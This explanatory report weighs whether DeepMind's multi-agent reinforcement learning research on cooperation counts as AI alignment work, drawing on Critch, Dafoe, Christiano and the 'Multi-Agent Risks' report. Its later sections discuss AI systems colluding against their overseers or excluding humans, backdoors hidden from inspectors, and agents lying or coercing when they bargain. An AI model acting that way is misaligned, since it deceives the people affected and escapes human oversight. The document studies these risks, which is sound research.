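# Whether DeepMind's multi-agent reinforcement learning research counted as alignment work

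## What DeepMind studied and what "alignment" means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Starting in 2017, researchers at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, used this method to study cooperation. They put agents into small simulated worlds where self-interest and the common good conflict, and recorded what the agents learned to do. In 2020, several of the same researchers helped found the field of cooperative AI, which is research on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare.

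AI alignment, in the usual technical sense, means getting an AI system to do what a person or organisation wants. The DeepMind research does not obviously fit that definition, because the first experiments involved only agents collecting points, with no person present. Whether the work counts depends partly on its findings and partly on how broadly "alignment" is defined, and people who worry about the same risks define it quite differently.

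### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

The simplest case has one agent. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The surroundings then change, partly because of what the agent did. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the standard formal statement. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected value of

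r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set γ at 0.99 by default, so a reward a hundred steps away counted for about 37% of the same reward now. Nobody shows the agent the right answer.

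The agents in that 2017 paper used a version of Q-learning. The method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step the estimate shifts:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that came next, α is a small step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the reward plus the best value the agent now expects from s′, and the value it had previously expected. The estimate rises if this difference is positive and falls if it is negative. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random so that it keeps learning about options it would otherwise ignore.

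The usual first example with two learners is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without consulting the other. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, whatever the value of p. Two Q-learners that meet for single rounds, with no memory of earlier ones, will both learn to rate defection above cooperation. Apart from the odd random move, they will settle at 1 each, while two agents that never discovered defection would earn 3 each. This happens even though each algorithm has correctly maximised its own reward.

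A social dilemma is a situation of this kind: each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so. Leibo and his co-authors use a precise version. Write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S for what that cooperator gets. R must exceed both P and S. Twice R must exceed T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. Finally, either T exceeds R, which they label greed, or P exceeds S, which they label fear. The payoffs above meet every condition, with greed and fear both present. (Their own table has 4 in place of 5, which makes no difference to the result.)

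Not every multi-agent problem is a dilemma. Agents that share one reward only have to coordinate, and in zero-sum games such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. The situations at issue here are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They are also awkward to analyze mathematically. The proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume that an action in a given state always has the same odds of leading to the same result, but a co-player who is also learning keeps changing those odds.

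### From apple gathering to teams of language models

Leibo and his co-authors argued in a 2017 paper that the Prisoner's Dilemma oversimplifies cooperation. A player in the classic game cooperates by picking a move, whereas people who share a fishery cooperate through long courses of behaviour, to varying degrees, and with only partial knowledge of what the others are doing. They therefore introduced the sequential social dilemma, which keeps the payoff structure but spreads the choice over many steps, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect.

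To check whether a simulated world is a sequential social dilemma, the experimenter picks a measurable behaviour and a cut-off that separate cooperative policies from defecting ones. The experimenter then plays policies from the two sets against each other and enters their long-run scores in a two-by-two table. The world qualifies if the table meets the conditions on R, P, S and T. In Gathering, one of the paper's two games, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects. It can also fire a beam, which earns nothing in itself, but two hits remove the other agent from play for a while. The experimenter measures defection by how often an agent fires.

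The purpose was descriptive. The paper's question was "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), DeepMind's post for general readers by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, compared the agents to the rational actor of economic theory and suggested that such models might help people understand and control the economy, traffic systems and the ecological health of the planet. The post does not mention risks from AI.

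Work on social preferences came next. One way to keep selfish agents from falling into mutual defection is to change what they are rewarded for. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), by Edward Hughes, Leibo and others, added a penalty for unequal outcomes to the agents' rewards. Another approach is reciprocity. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, does very well in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but there is no single last move to copy when cooperation takes hundreds of steps. In 2019 Eccles, Hughes and colleagues therefore designed a learning algorithm whose agents respond in kind to a co-player's extended behaviour.

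*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the research a name and a programme by calling for a field devoted to helping "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Seven of the eight authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The first, Allan Dafoe, was at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that reinforcement learning research had concentrated too heavily on games such as Go and chess, in which players have nothing to cooperate about.

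A year later, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common benchmark, a suite of simulated worlds with more than 80 test scenarios. Researchers can train agents in one of these worlds for as long as they like, then test them in the same world with co-players they never met in training. DeepMind's accompanying post, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), gave the example of autonomous vehicles, which can encounter weather, lighting or social environments that their developers did not plan for. A 2023 contest on cooperating with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive games used the suite, as Foerster, Conitzer and colleagues reported.

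Meanwhile, developers began forming groups from a different kind of agent. An agent that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has ordinary language, broad knowledge and its developer's alignment training before it interacts with other agents. A Gathering agent starts with none of these. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues at Harvard, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic, studies the newer kind. It compares a single language-model agent with a team of nine, one project manager and eight coders, and finds that the teams do worse on safety goals in most of its tests. It cites the 2020 agenda and the 2023 review as a separate line of work from research on language-model teams, which suggests how far apart the two literatures had grown.

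Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel worked on most of the DeepMind sequence. Leibo is first author of the 2017 paper and the contact author for Melting Pot. Graepel is listed last on both and on the 2020 agenda, a position usually given to a senior researcher in machine-learning papers. Hughes worked on both the papers on social preferences and the agenda.

DeepMind also had a separate group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Andrew Critch mentioned this group in passing in a 2020 survey of research areas. Reading lists are a crude measure, but his suggest that the safety group and the multi-agent researchers had little to do with each other. He lists six papers under preference learning, the attempt to learn what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. Three have Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as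 an author, and none has Leibo, Hughes or Graepel. Under multi-agent reinforcement learning, he lists two papers by Hughes and Leibo and none by Legg.

### Narrow alignment, broad alignment and existential safety

Critch estimated that about half of his motivation for writing the survey was a concern that progress in AI alignment would not be enough to keep AI from threatening humanity's existence. He also thought a number of blogs were wrong to use "alignment", "safety" and "existential safety" as near-synonyms. He was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and had spent two years on a report with David Krueger. CHAI's notice, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), describes the report as an attempt to explain how twenty-nine research directions relate to existential risk.

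Critch uses "AI alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. He distinguishes intent alignment, in which the system tries to do this, from impact alignment, in which it succeeds. An assistant that tries to book the right flight but misreads the date is aligned in intent but not in impact. Critch reads Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Clarifying AI Alignment* as being about intent, and Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda as almost entirely about impact, so the technical literature has used "alignment" in more than one way.

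In the broad sense, alignment is the goal that humanity develop and use AI technology as a whole in ways that fit human values. Critch considers this goal important but does not want to call it alignment. He argues that AI researchers already understand the word in its narrow sense, and that in democracies the larger task more or less has a name already, AI governance.

He defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, such as a self-driving car hitting someone. AI existential safety is the extreme case, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or harm of comparable moral weight. He insists that alignment alone is not enough for existential safety. Most alignment work concerns one person and one system, while he expects the hardest dangers to come from interactions among many people and many systems.

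Whether DeepMind's research counts as alignment work depends largely on the definition. The broad sense covers nearly any sincere attempt to make AI systems cooperate for human benefit, while the narrow sense hardly covers research with no human in the loop. Dafoe and colleagues used the narrow sense and placed alignment largely outside their field, because cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given. Calling the research alignment work therefore requires either the broad sense or an argument that the founders of the field did not make in those terms. Their definition leaves open the separate question of whether the research served existential safety.

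Critch also sorts ten research areas by the number of humans and AI systems involved. For each area, he names the simplest arrangement to which it applies.

| Humans | AI systems | Areas that Critch places there |
|---|---|---|
| None | One | Robustness to unfamiliar conditions; agent foundations (the theory of what agents are) |
| None | Several | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
| One | One | Preference learning; side-effect minimisation; human-robot interaction; interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |
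| One | Several | No area |
| Several | One | Fairness; computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) |
| Several | Several | Accountability |

In its simplest form, multi-agent reinforcement learning falls in a row without people, near the end of the scale where Critch places less important and less neglected problems. But he is most interested in work that trains agents separately, gives them competing objectives and lets them communicate, because he thinks AI systems from different human institutions are likely to interact under those conditions. If each agent represents a person or a company, the research moves to the bottom row, though it is unclear whether the findings would still hold.

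The empty row covers one person directing a team of agents. Critch's 2020 list had no research area specific to this arrangement, which is the closest to the one Srinivasan and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Four tests

The tests below were written for this report. They draw on the distinctions above, but no author named so far proposed them as a set.

1. Does the work help an AI do what its principal wants? The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts, so this is alignment in the narrow sense, intent and impact together. A method for learning a user's preferences would be a clear pass. Gathering has no user, and the experimenters fix the reward in advance. A case for work of that kind has to run through situations in which serving a principal well means dealing competently with somebody else's agent.

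2. Does it reduce a serious risk from AI? Existential safety sits at the top of this scale, but grave harm short of extinction counts as well. Research can do badly on the question about principals and still do well here. What it needs is a specific danger and a believable route from the result to less of that danger. A general sense that cooperation is good will not do.

3. Does it advance safety more than capability? This is a question about differential progress, which means advancing protective or beneficial abilities faster than the dangerous ones related to them. Almost any useful safety technique also makes AI more useful, so a side benefit to capability is no objection on its own. The difficulty with cooperation is that it has two parts. Cooperative skill is the ability to find, agree on and keep to arrangements that benefit all parties to them, and a cartel needs it as much as a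 charity does. Cooperative disposition is a tendency to be generous or considerate, whatever the skill. An experiment that raises agents' joint score may have improved either one. Critch, it should be said, does not let ordinary alignment research off this question: he thinks that progress there speeds up the release of powerful systems.

4. Do its results hold for the systems that carry the risk? Those are mainly frontier systems, the most capable of their time, which today run on large language models. The word for a finding that carries over from one kind of system to another is transfer. Trained agents from Melting Pot cannot make the trip themselves. As Leibo and colleagues point out, a policy from one of its worlds may not even work in another, because the observations and the available actions can differ. What might transfer is a method of training, a way of measuring, or a regularity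 about how learners behave in groups. A failure here also undercuts the case on risk, since a result that does not hold for frontier systems cannot make those systems less dangerous. Melting Pot does test generalisation, but to new co-players in a familiar world, which is a much shorter step than the one from a grid of apples to a model that writes software.

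## Why agents that obey their users can still fail together

Several AI systems can each do exactly what their principals want and still leave every principal worse off than necessary, even if no system is misaligned or makes a mistake. This is the main theoretical argument for treating cooperation as a separate safety problem.

### Two obedient delegates

Suppose two fishing companies share a lake, and each lets an AI agent set its catch for the season. Each agent's only instruction is to earn as much as possible for its own company, and it follows that instruction perfectly. Fishing lightly counts as cooperating and fishing heavily as defecting. The payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section. Each company gets 3 if both fish lightly and 1 if both fish heavily. If only one fishes heavily, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

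Defecting pays more whatever the other side does, so both agents fish heavily and each company gets 1 where 3 was available.

Neither company has grounds to complain about its own agent, because holding back would have earned the company nothing. Each agent already does what its company intends, so making either one more loyal would change nothing. Better information would not help either, because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already know everything about the game. Even if the agents talked and agreed to hold back, each would still earn more by breaking the agreement.

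The agents lack a way to make binding promises that depend on what the other agent does. If A's agent binds itself to fish lightly whatever happens, B's agent earns 5 by fishing heavily and A gets 0. If A's agent can instead bind itself to hold back if and only if B's agent does, B's agent earns 3 by holding back and 1 by fishing heavily. It therefore holds back, and both companies get 3 without any change to either agent's goals.

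Breaking the commitment has to carry a penalty, since A's agent would still gain 2 by cheating a partner who held back. A contract that fined any heavy fisher more than 2 would be enough. Heavy fishing would then earn less than 3 against a light fisher and less than 0 against a heavy one, so holding back would be better either way. Someone would have to check the catch and collect the fine.

Repeated dealings can also lead agents to hold back. Suppose the agents meet every season, and each holds back until the other overfishes, then fishes heavily for good. With γ as the discount factor, holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while overfishing is worth 5 now and 1 in every later season, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Holding back is at least as good when γ is ½ or more. Even then, the agents may not hold back, because heavy fishing by both in every season is also stable.

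The outcome also depends on whether the agents know which season is the last. If they do, both defect in that season because there is no future cooperation to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in the season before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Dafoe and colleagues note that this reasoning requires as many layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge as there are seasons, and that agents with fewer layers can keep cooperating, so better reasoning can make the outcome worse.

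*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives a more everyday example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody intends to keep.

### The 2020 agenda and its argument for starting early

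*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* groups the abilities agents need to cooperate into four categories: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues use small games to illustrate the differences between them.

Understanding means being able to predict what others will do, often by knowing what they want. Imagine two researchers choosing between problem C and problem D. One prefers C regardless of what the other does. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work together, but doesn't know the first one's preference. The paper gives the flexible researcher a payoff of 1 for working together on either problem, 0 for working alone on D and −0.1 for working alone on C. Choosing C is then the better option only if the chance that the other researcher will choose it is above about 52%. If the flexible researcher knew that the other preferred C, they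 would choose C too.

In other games, everyone knows the payoffs but it is still unclear what to do. Suppose two hunters each gain 1 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare is worth 0. It is stable for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. Communication is enough here, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by following through. Talk is less useful when interests diverge. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that they will drive straight on, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

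The fishing agents needed a way to commit to cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues list several, including reputation, contracts, a trusted third party and secure hardware. They give the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as an example of a conditional promise among many parties. US states that join it promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same, so no state has to take the risk alone.

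Institutions are the rules that support all this, from a convention about which side of the road to drive on to a court that enforces contracts. The fine on heavy fishing would also be an institution. The paper mentions political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

One of two arguments in the paper for AI researchers taking this up now is that their field has neglected it. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to classify papers by the kind of game they studied, then compared what different fields cited. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy, but the gap is large.

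The other argument is that as AI systems spread, society could accidentally lock itself into poor arrangements, because cooperation depends heavily on established vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols. Other things being equal, then, "earlier is better". This is plausible, but the paper gives it only a few lines and no evidence from AI.

Hammond and colleagues later trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Evidently, two systems that each follow their training can still fail as a pair. But the experimenters built the clash in, so the result does not show how often such clashes would arise on their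 own. They also did not test for lock-in, which further requires a bad convention to survive after people have noticed it.

### Skill, disposition and the faithful delegate

Dafoe distinguishes a disposition to cooperate from skill at cooperating, and says cooperative AI is about the skill. He drew this distinction when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. Wiblin had suggested that today's chatbots already seem cooperative by nature and that developers could scale up the same training. Dafoe replied that this confuses disposition with skill. He agreed that current models are nice, but said they mostly deal with individual users, so it is an open question how well they would solve a cooperation problem between several parties.

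Dafoe also doubts that niceness would survive where interests conflict. A person making a deal wants the AI to be "a faithful delegate to the interests of the principal", not to some notion of the social good. In the fishing example, an agent that holds back unconditionally earns its company 0 against a heavy fisher, while a selfish agent earns 1, so the company would soon replace the agent that holds back. The useful question is whether an agent loyal to A and an agent loyal to B can find and secure the outcome worth 3 to each. If they can't, he suggests a mediator that both sides trust, to which each could disclose its goals and its alternatives to a deal.

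This is a problem for part of DeepMind's own research. The 2018 penalty for unequal outcomes changed the agents' dispositions, and Hammond and colleagues, who include Hughes and Leibo, classify it that way. They add that modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help if independent, self-interested companies develop the agents. If Dafoe is right, no fishing company would choose a delegate with that penalty unless its competitors had to use one too. The 2019 work on reciprocity fits his view better, because an agent that repays a partner in kind can still serve a selfish principal.

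Dafoe's forecast assumes that principals can choose how ruthless their delegates are. A handful of developers train most of the widely used models, and they could decline to supply ruthless negotiators. Market competition might make them relent, but the theory does not predict whether it would.

### How the losses could become catastrophic

Dafoe extends the argument from a depleted lake to a threat to humanity by considering conflict between great powers. Several states could each have AI systems that serve them faithfully, but those systems would be serving conflicting interests. He cites the world wars and how much risk of nuclear war American and Soviet leaders were willing to accept.

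In the same interview he makes a stronger claim, that solving alignment may not be necessary. If developers had solved 90% of the problem and knew that their systems became untrustworthy beyond a certain scale, a well-coordinated humanity could keep the systems below that scale. But this assumes people know what that scale is, and finding it is one of the difficult parts of alignment.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the survey discussed in the previous section, Critch (2020) expects successful alignment to cause trouble even without hostile states. Once people and companies have powerful systems that do as they are told, their use of those systems will make society much more complicated. People will find it harder to follow what is happening and to hold the international economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive. Events will move too fast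 for people to monitor, so algorithms will have to govern other algorithms. Critch doubts that existing legal norms could keep such an economy stable.

In the discussion below the survey, he compared giving everyone a user-aligned system to "turning up the volume" on individual agency. He wrote that this would not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. This was a personal estimate, and he showed no calculation for it.

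Critch had already made a related case with David Krueger in their 2020 report on existential safety, which frames the risk around what people delegate to AI systems and who is responsible for delegating it. Hammond and colleagues cite that report, among others, for the claim that agents aligned with different actors can still come into conflict if those actors' interests diverge. They found the report's stories of catastrophe illuminating but wanted more concrete, smaller-scale examples.

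"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" mainly contributes a distinction between three ways a group of agents can fail, separating mechanisms that earlier writers had not distinguished. More than forty people contributed to the report, and it was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which Dafoe helped found and which exists to promote this research.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Likely effect of more capable AI |
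|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents choose actions that do not fit together | Tends to shrink |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | The agents miss an outcome that all of them would prefer | May get worse |
| Collusion | Overlapping or shared | The agents cooperate where people want them to compete | May get worse |

They also describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely, among them private information, weak commitments and feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome in which somebody could gain without anybody else losing (an outcome off the Pareto frontier). Heavy fishing by both companies therefore counts as conflict, since both prefer 3 to 1. The outcome in which one company gets 5 and the other 0 does not count, because any change would leave the winner worse off, so an agent could avoid "conflict"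 in this sense by exploiting its partner completely.

Bargaining shows why conflict might not shrink as AI improves. Suppose a seller's agent offers a licence that costs the seller nothing to grant. The buyer's agent knows what the licence is worth to the buyer, but the seller's agent knows only that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the seller's agent names one final price, x, it makes a sale with probability (100 − x)/100, so it expects to earn x(100 − x)/100, which is highest at x = 50. At that price, there is no sale half the time because the buyer values the licence at less than 50, although a lower price would have left both sides better off.

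Even a more capable agent for the seller would ask for 50. The buyer's agent could say that the licence is worth only 30 to the buyer, but a loyal agent would say that even if it were false. When the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, it can be impossible to guarantee efficient trade, as the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI may not remove such failures, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

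### When work on conflict adds anything to alignment work

The argument so far shows only that obedient agents can fail. Technical research on conflict is worth doing alongside ordinary alignment research only if two further conditions hold.

Advanced agents may sometimes end up in conflict even though it wastes resources. They might not consider the conflict costly. An agent that had acquired something like spite, for example, might prefer a fight to any settlement the other side would accept. Agents might also become capable of a damaging fight before they become capable of avoiding one. Credible commitments and proof of private information would let rational agents settle many disputes, but the first side to adopt such tools may make itself vulnerable, and proving what a complex program will do may be computationally infeasible.

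The research also matters only if it adds something to ordinary alignment. Developers might build obedient agents whose design doesn't let them make or check commitments, and find this out only once the agents are in a serious dispute. Or alignment might fail, and work on conflict could still limit the damage, for example if a change to early training kept a system from becoming spiteful.

The relevant conflicts are those that none of the principals would endorse after thinking it over. If a government knowingly orders an unjustified war and its agents obey, the fault lies in human motives, and making the agents better at bargaining would not remove it. This considerably narrows Dafoe's argument from great-power rivalry, leaving only the wars that neither side wanted and that mistrust or a misjudged bluff caused.

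Under these conditions, a loyal and capable agent in the fishing example would tell its company that a treaty was worth 2 more per season and offer to draft one, rather than simply overfish. The loss would persist only if no treaty were available or the agents could not find or enforce one. According to the two main objections to this research, such obstacles would not last.

### Whether existing institutions would be enough

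Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned Critch in the comments below the survey. He argued that if researchers learn to align one system with one person, there are obvious default ways to handle many people and many systems. The same techniques can align a system with an organisation, so firms and governments can use AI as they use staff. AI systems that represent individuals can deal with each other through markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but asked which of the biggest ones technical research could address.

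In the fishing case, his answer works as long as a court can see the catches and impose the fine. The companies then need only a contract and loyal agents that read it, not specially cooperative ones.

Critch had also argued that society would become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano replied that an AI which helps people understand and influence social structures is doing ordinary alignment work, because it serves its user's interests. He thought that improving institutions directly was one of the most important things anyone could do, but that most of this work would not look like AI research and computer scientists were probably not the best people to do it. He also favoured making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society, which leaves some room for Dafoe's programme.

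Critch answered that making systems more aligned with their users does not solve the problem, because the systems also have to fit into the rest of society. He thinks this depends on how a system is built as well as what it aims at. It should be transparent, and outsiders should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing, causing political instability and competitive pressure. Christiano might hope that a well-aligned system would work out that its users want these properties and change itself to have them. Critch would prefer to build them in from the start, and thinks this is necessary to bring existential risk below 3% or even 1%.

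Both sides rely on a prediction about how institutions will perform under conditions nobody had observed by 2020. Christiano's argument depends on courts, regulators and markets continuing to work, or improving fast enough, when AI systems carry out most of the activity they oversee, while Critch's depends on them falling behind. Neither offered a way to test his prediction. Critch's reply makes a better case for research on transparency and fairness than for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which was near the bottom of his own list of research areas.

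Another commenter, Sammy Martin, defended experiments like DeepMind's more directly. He suggested that studying how reinforcement learning agents behave in social dilemmas might reveal some damaging way in which future AI systems tend to coordinate, and that a specific regulation might then prevent it. He argued that it is premature to assume, before anyone has done the research, that AI needs the same institutional repairs as everything else, and Christiano agreed. On Martin's argument, the experiments can provide useful warnings without producing better agents, but only if simple learners and advanced systems go wrong in similar ways.

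### Whether cooperative skill comes free with intelligence

The other objection accepts that cooperation matters but expects that it will develop without separate work. Dafoe calls the strong version the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that as AI approaches and passes human-level generality, its ability to cooperate grows so much that AI systems can solve even global coordination problems. He credits Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, with arguing for it. If the hypothesis is true, it makes sense to work on alignment and leave cooperation to the aligned systems.

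There are good reasons to think AI systems could avoid these failures. An agent that cannot strike deals is bad at its job, as Wiblin pointed out, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. AI systems can also exchange far more information than human negotiators would have patience for. A developer can test a model on many past cases and then run an exact copy in the next one, which is better evidence of how it will behave than any reference for a human. In Shulman's proposal, as Dafoe describes it, two rival AI systems jointly build a third, each verifies that the third has no hidden bias towards the other side, and both let it decide.

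Similarity between agents could also help them cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, in which an agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the other will probably choose as it does. Suppose the fishing agents run on the same model, and each believes their choices will match with probability m. Cooperating is then worth 3m on average, and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better when m exceeds 5/7, about 71%. This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. If only causal effects count, defecting is still worth 1 or 2 more whatever the other agent does. But two delegates could realistically be built on the same model, a possibility that the standard treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out.

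Dafoe grants that almost any path of AI development will produce some cooperative skill. His main argument against the strong hypothesis is that AI systems may understand each other less well than people do. Humans share a biology and much of their culture, want a fairly limited range of things, and can often read each other's faces. Democratic governments can also read each other's newspapers. But an AI system might have very unusual goals. For example, most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their company's value or wiped it out, but an AI that valued each extra dollar equally would be indifferent.

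Inspecting the other system may not help much either. A bargainer has little reason to let its opponent look inside it, and even an inspector with permission might miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the system to different behaviour. Shulman's proposal for a jointly built arbiter depends on ruling out backdoors. Dafoe finds the proposal compelling, but says nobody should count on AI solving commitment problems.

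These arguments are strongest for systems with very different origins and weaker for today's. Hammond and colleagues note that many systems derive from the same underlying models, which may make it easier for them to reason about one another. The bargaining example shows that intelligence alone does not remove the incentive to hide information, but a sufficiently capable system might invent a way to prove what it knows. Dafoe imagines a partial solution in which each side puts its agent into a sealed environment that releases only the agreed deal, or the news that there is none, so that the agents can speak freely without exposing private information.

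His fallback holds even if the strong hypothesis is true. Cooperative skill might eventually arrive, but only after AI has sped up technological change and multiplied the disputes that need settling. He would therefore like it to come early relative to other abilities. Some safety researchers want it to come later, because they think socially unsophisticated systems would be easier for people to control. The better order depends partly on how dangerous cooperation among AI systems would be, since they could collude against their overseers or exclude outsiders.

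Researchers can measure whether cooperative skill lags behind other abilities. Dafoe said in the interview that the field still needed an empirical science of how cooperatively intelligent AI systems are. If bargaining and commitment improve in step with general capability, that would support Christiano and Shulman's view, at least over the range tested, while a persistent gap would support Dafoe's. Experiments with small agents trained from scratch cannot by themselves show whether such a gap persists, because those agents do not become more generally capable in the relevant sense.

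It is also uncertain how much difference early research makes. Dafoe suggests that if safety researchers had not developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, the market might have demanded an equivalent perhaps two years later. The same reasoning applies to cooperation. Customers will pay for an agent that gets them good deals, so that ability would probably have come anyway. They have less reason to pay for a shared test of how well agents from different makers cooperate, which Dafoe calls "a kind of public good". By that standard, a benchmark such as Melting Pot is more likely to have made a difference than a stronger negotiating algorithm, though Dafoe does not estimate how much sooner cooperative skill would arrive as a result.

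## Why better cooperation among AI systems could be dangerous

Cooperation benefits those who cooperate, but it can help or harm everyone else. Research that makes AI systems better at striking deals could therefore increase the dangers of AI even if it works as intended. The founders of cooperative AI knew this and included a section on possible downsides in their 2020 agenda.

### A deal that somebody else pays for

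The two fishing companies each earn 1 if both fish heavily and 3 if both hold back. Suppose that when both hold back, the smaller catch raises the price of fish and costs the town's customers 10 in total.

| | Company A | Company B | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fish heavily | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | −10 | −4 |

The agents have solved their dilemma, but the town's total payoff has fallen from 2 to −4. This total assumes that the payoffs are in comparable units, such as money. The companies gain 4 between them, so their deal benefits the town only if the customers lose less than 4. A researcher who recorded only the two agents' scores would see them triple and miss the customers' loss.

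In principle the customers could prevent the deal by paying each company 3 to keep fishing heavily. Each company would then end up with 4, and the customers would lose 6 instead of 10. All three parties would prefer that to the deal. But the customers would have to notice the deal in time, organise themselves and make sure the companies kept their word. Paying would also give the companies a reason to threaten more deals of the same kind.

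Dafoe calls this problem exclusion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that schools forbid students to cooperate on tests, and that markets have rules about how companies may deal with each other. Wiblin adds the Mafia, whose members cooperate intensely without a court to enforce their agreements. New ways for agents to trust each other without a court might help criminals more than law-abiding companies, which already have contracts.

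The outsiders could also be people in general. Wiblin gave the example of factory farming. Humans have become much better at cooperating with each other, and some of the results have harmed pigs and cows, which cannot negotiate. Dafoe thought this might be "a cautionary tale for humans". If AI systems deal with each other at machine speed and in their own vocabulary, people could lose their roles as trading partners and decision makers.

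Critch has a similar worry and a low opinion of the research in general. He expects multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thinks the most useful projects are those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent fleets from fighting and harming bystanders. But he warns that even these projects make it easier for machines to cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans". People might gradually lose influence, and machines that cooperate better and faster than they do might replace them entirely.

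He gave the area 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, and gave preference learning, a standard topic in alignment research, only 1. He called his scores entirely subjective.

### How the same skills serve deception and threats

The 2020 agenda also discusses coercion, which means using threats or force to get something from another party. Unlike exclusion, which harms people outside a deal, coercion harms one of the parties. It relies largely on the skills that the agenda is meant to improve.

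When one agent gets better at understanding another, the total gain can rise while the other side ends up worse off. In the licence sale from the previous section, the seller's agent could not tell the buyer's valuation, so it charged 50 and made a sale half the time. On average the seller earned 25 and the buyer gained 12.5, for a total of 37.5. If the seller's agent could read the buyer's agent well enough to know the valuation exactly, it would charge slightly less than that and every sale would go through. The total would rise to 50, but the seller would take almost all of it.

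An agent with mixed motives has to learn to send messages that others will take as honest, and to tell when others are lying. Dafoe and colleagues observe that the same abilities also help agents communicate coercively.

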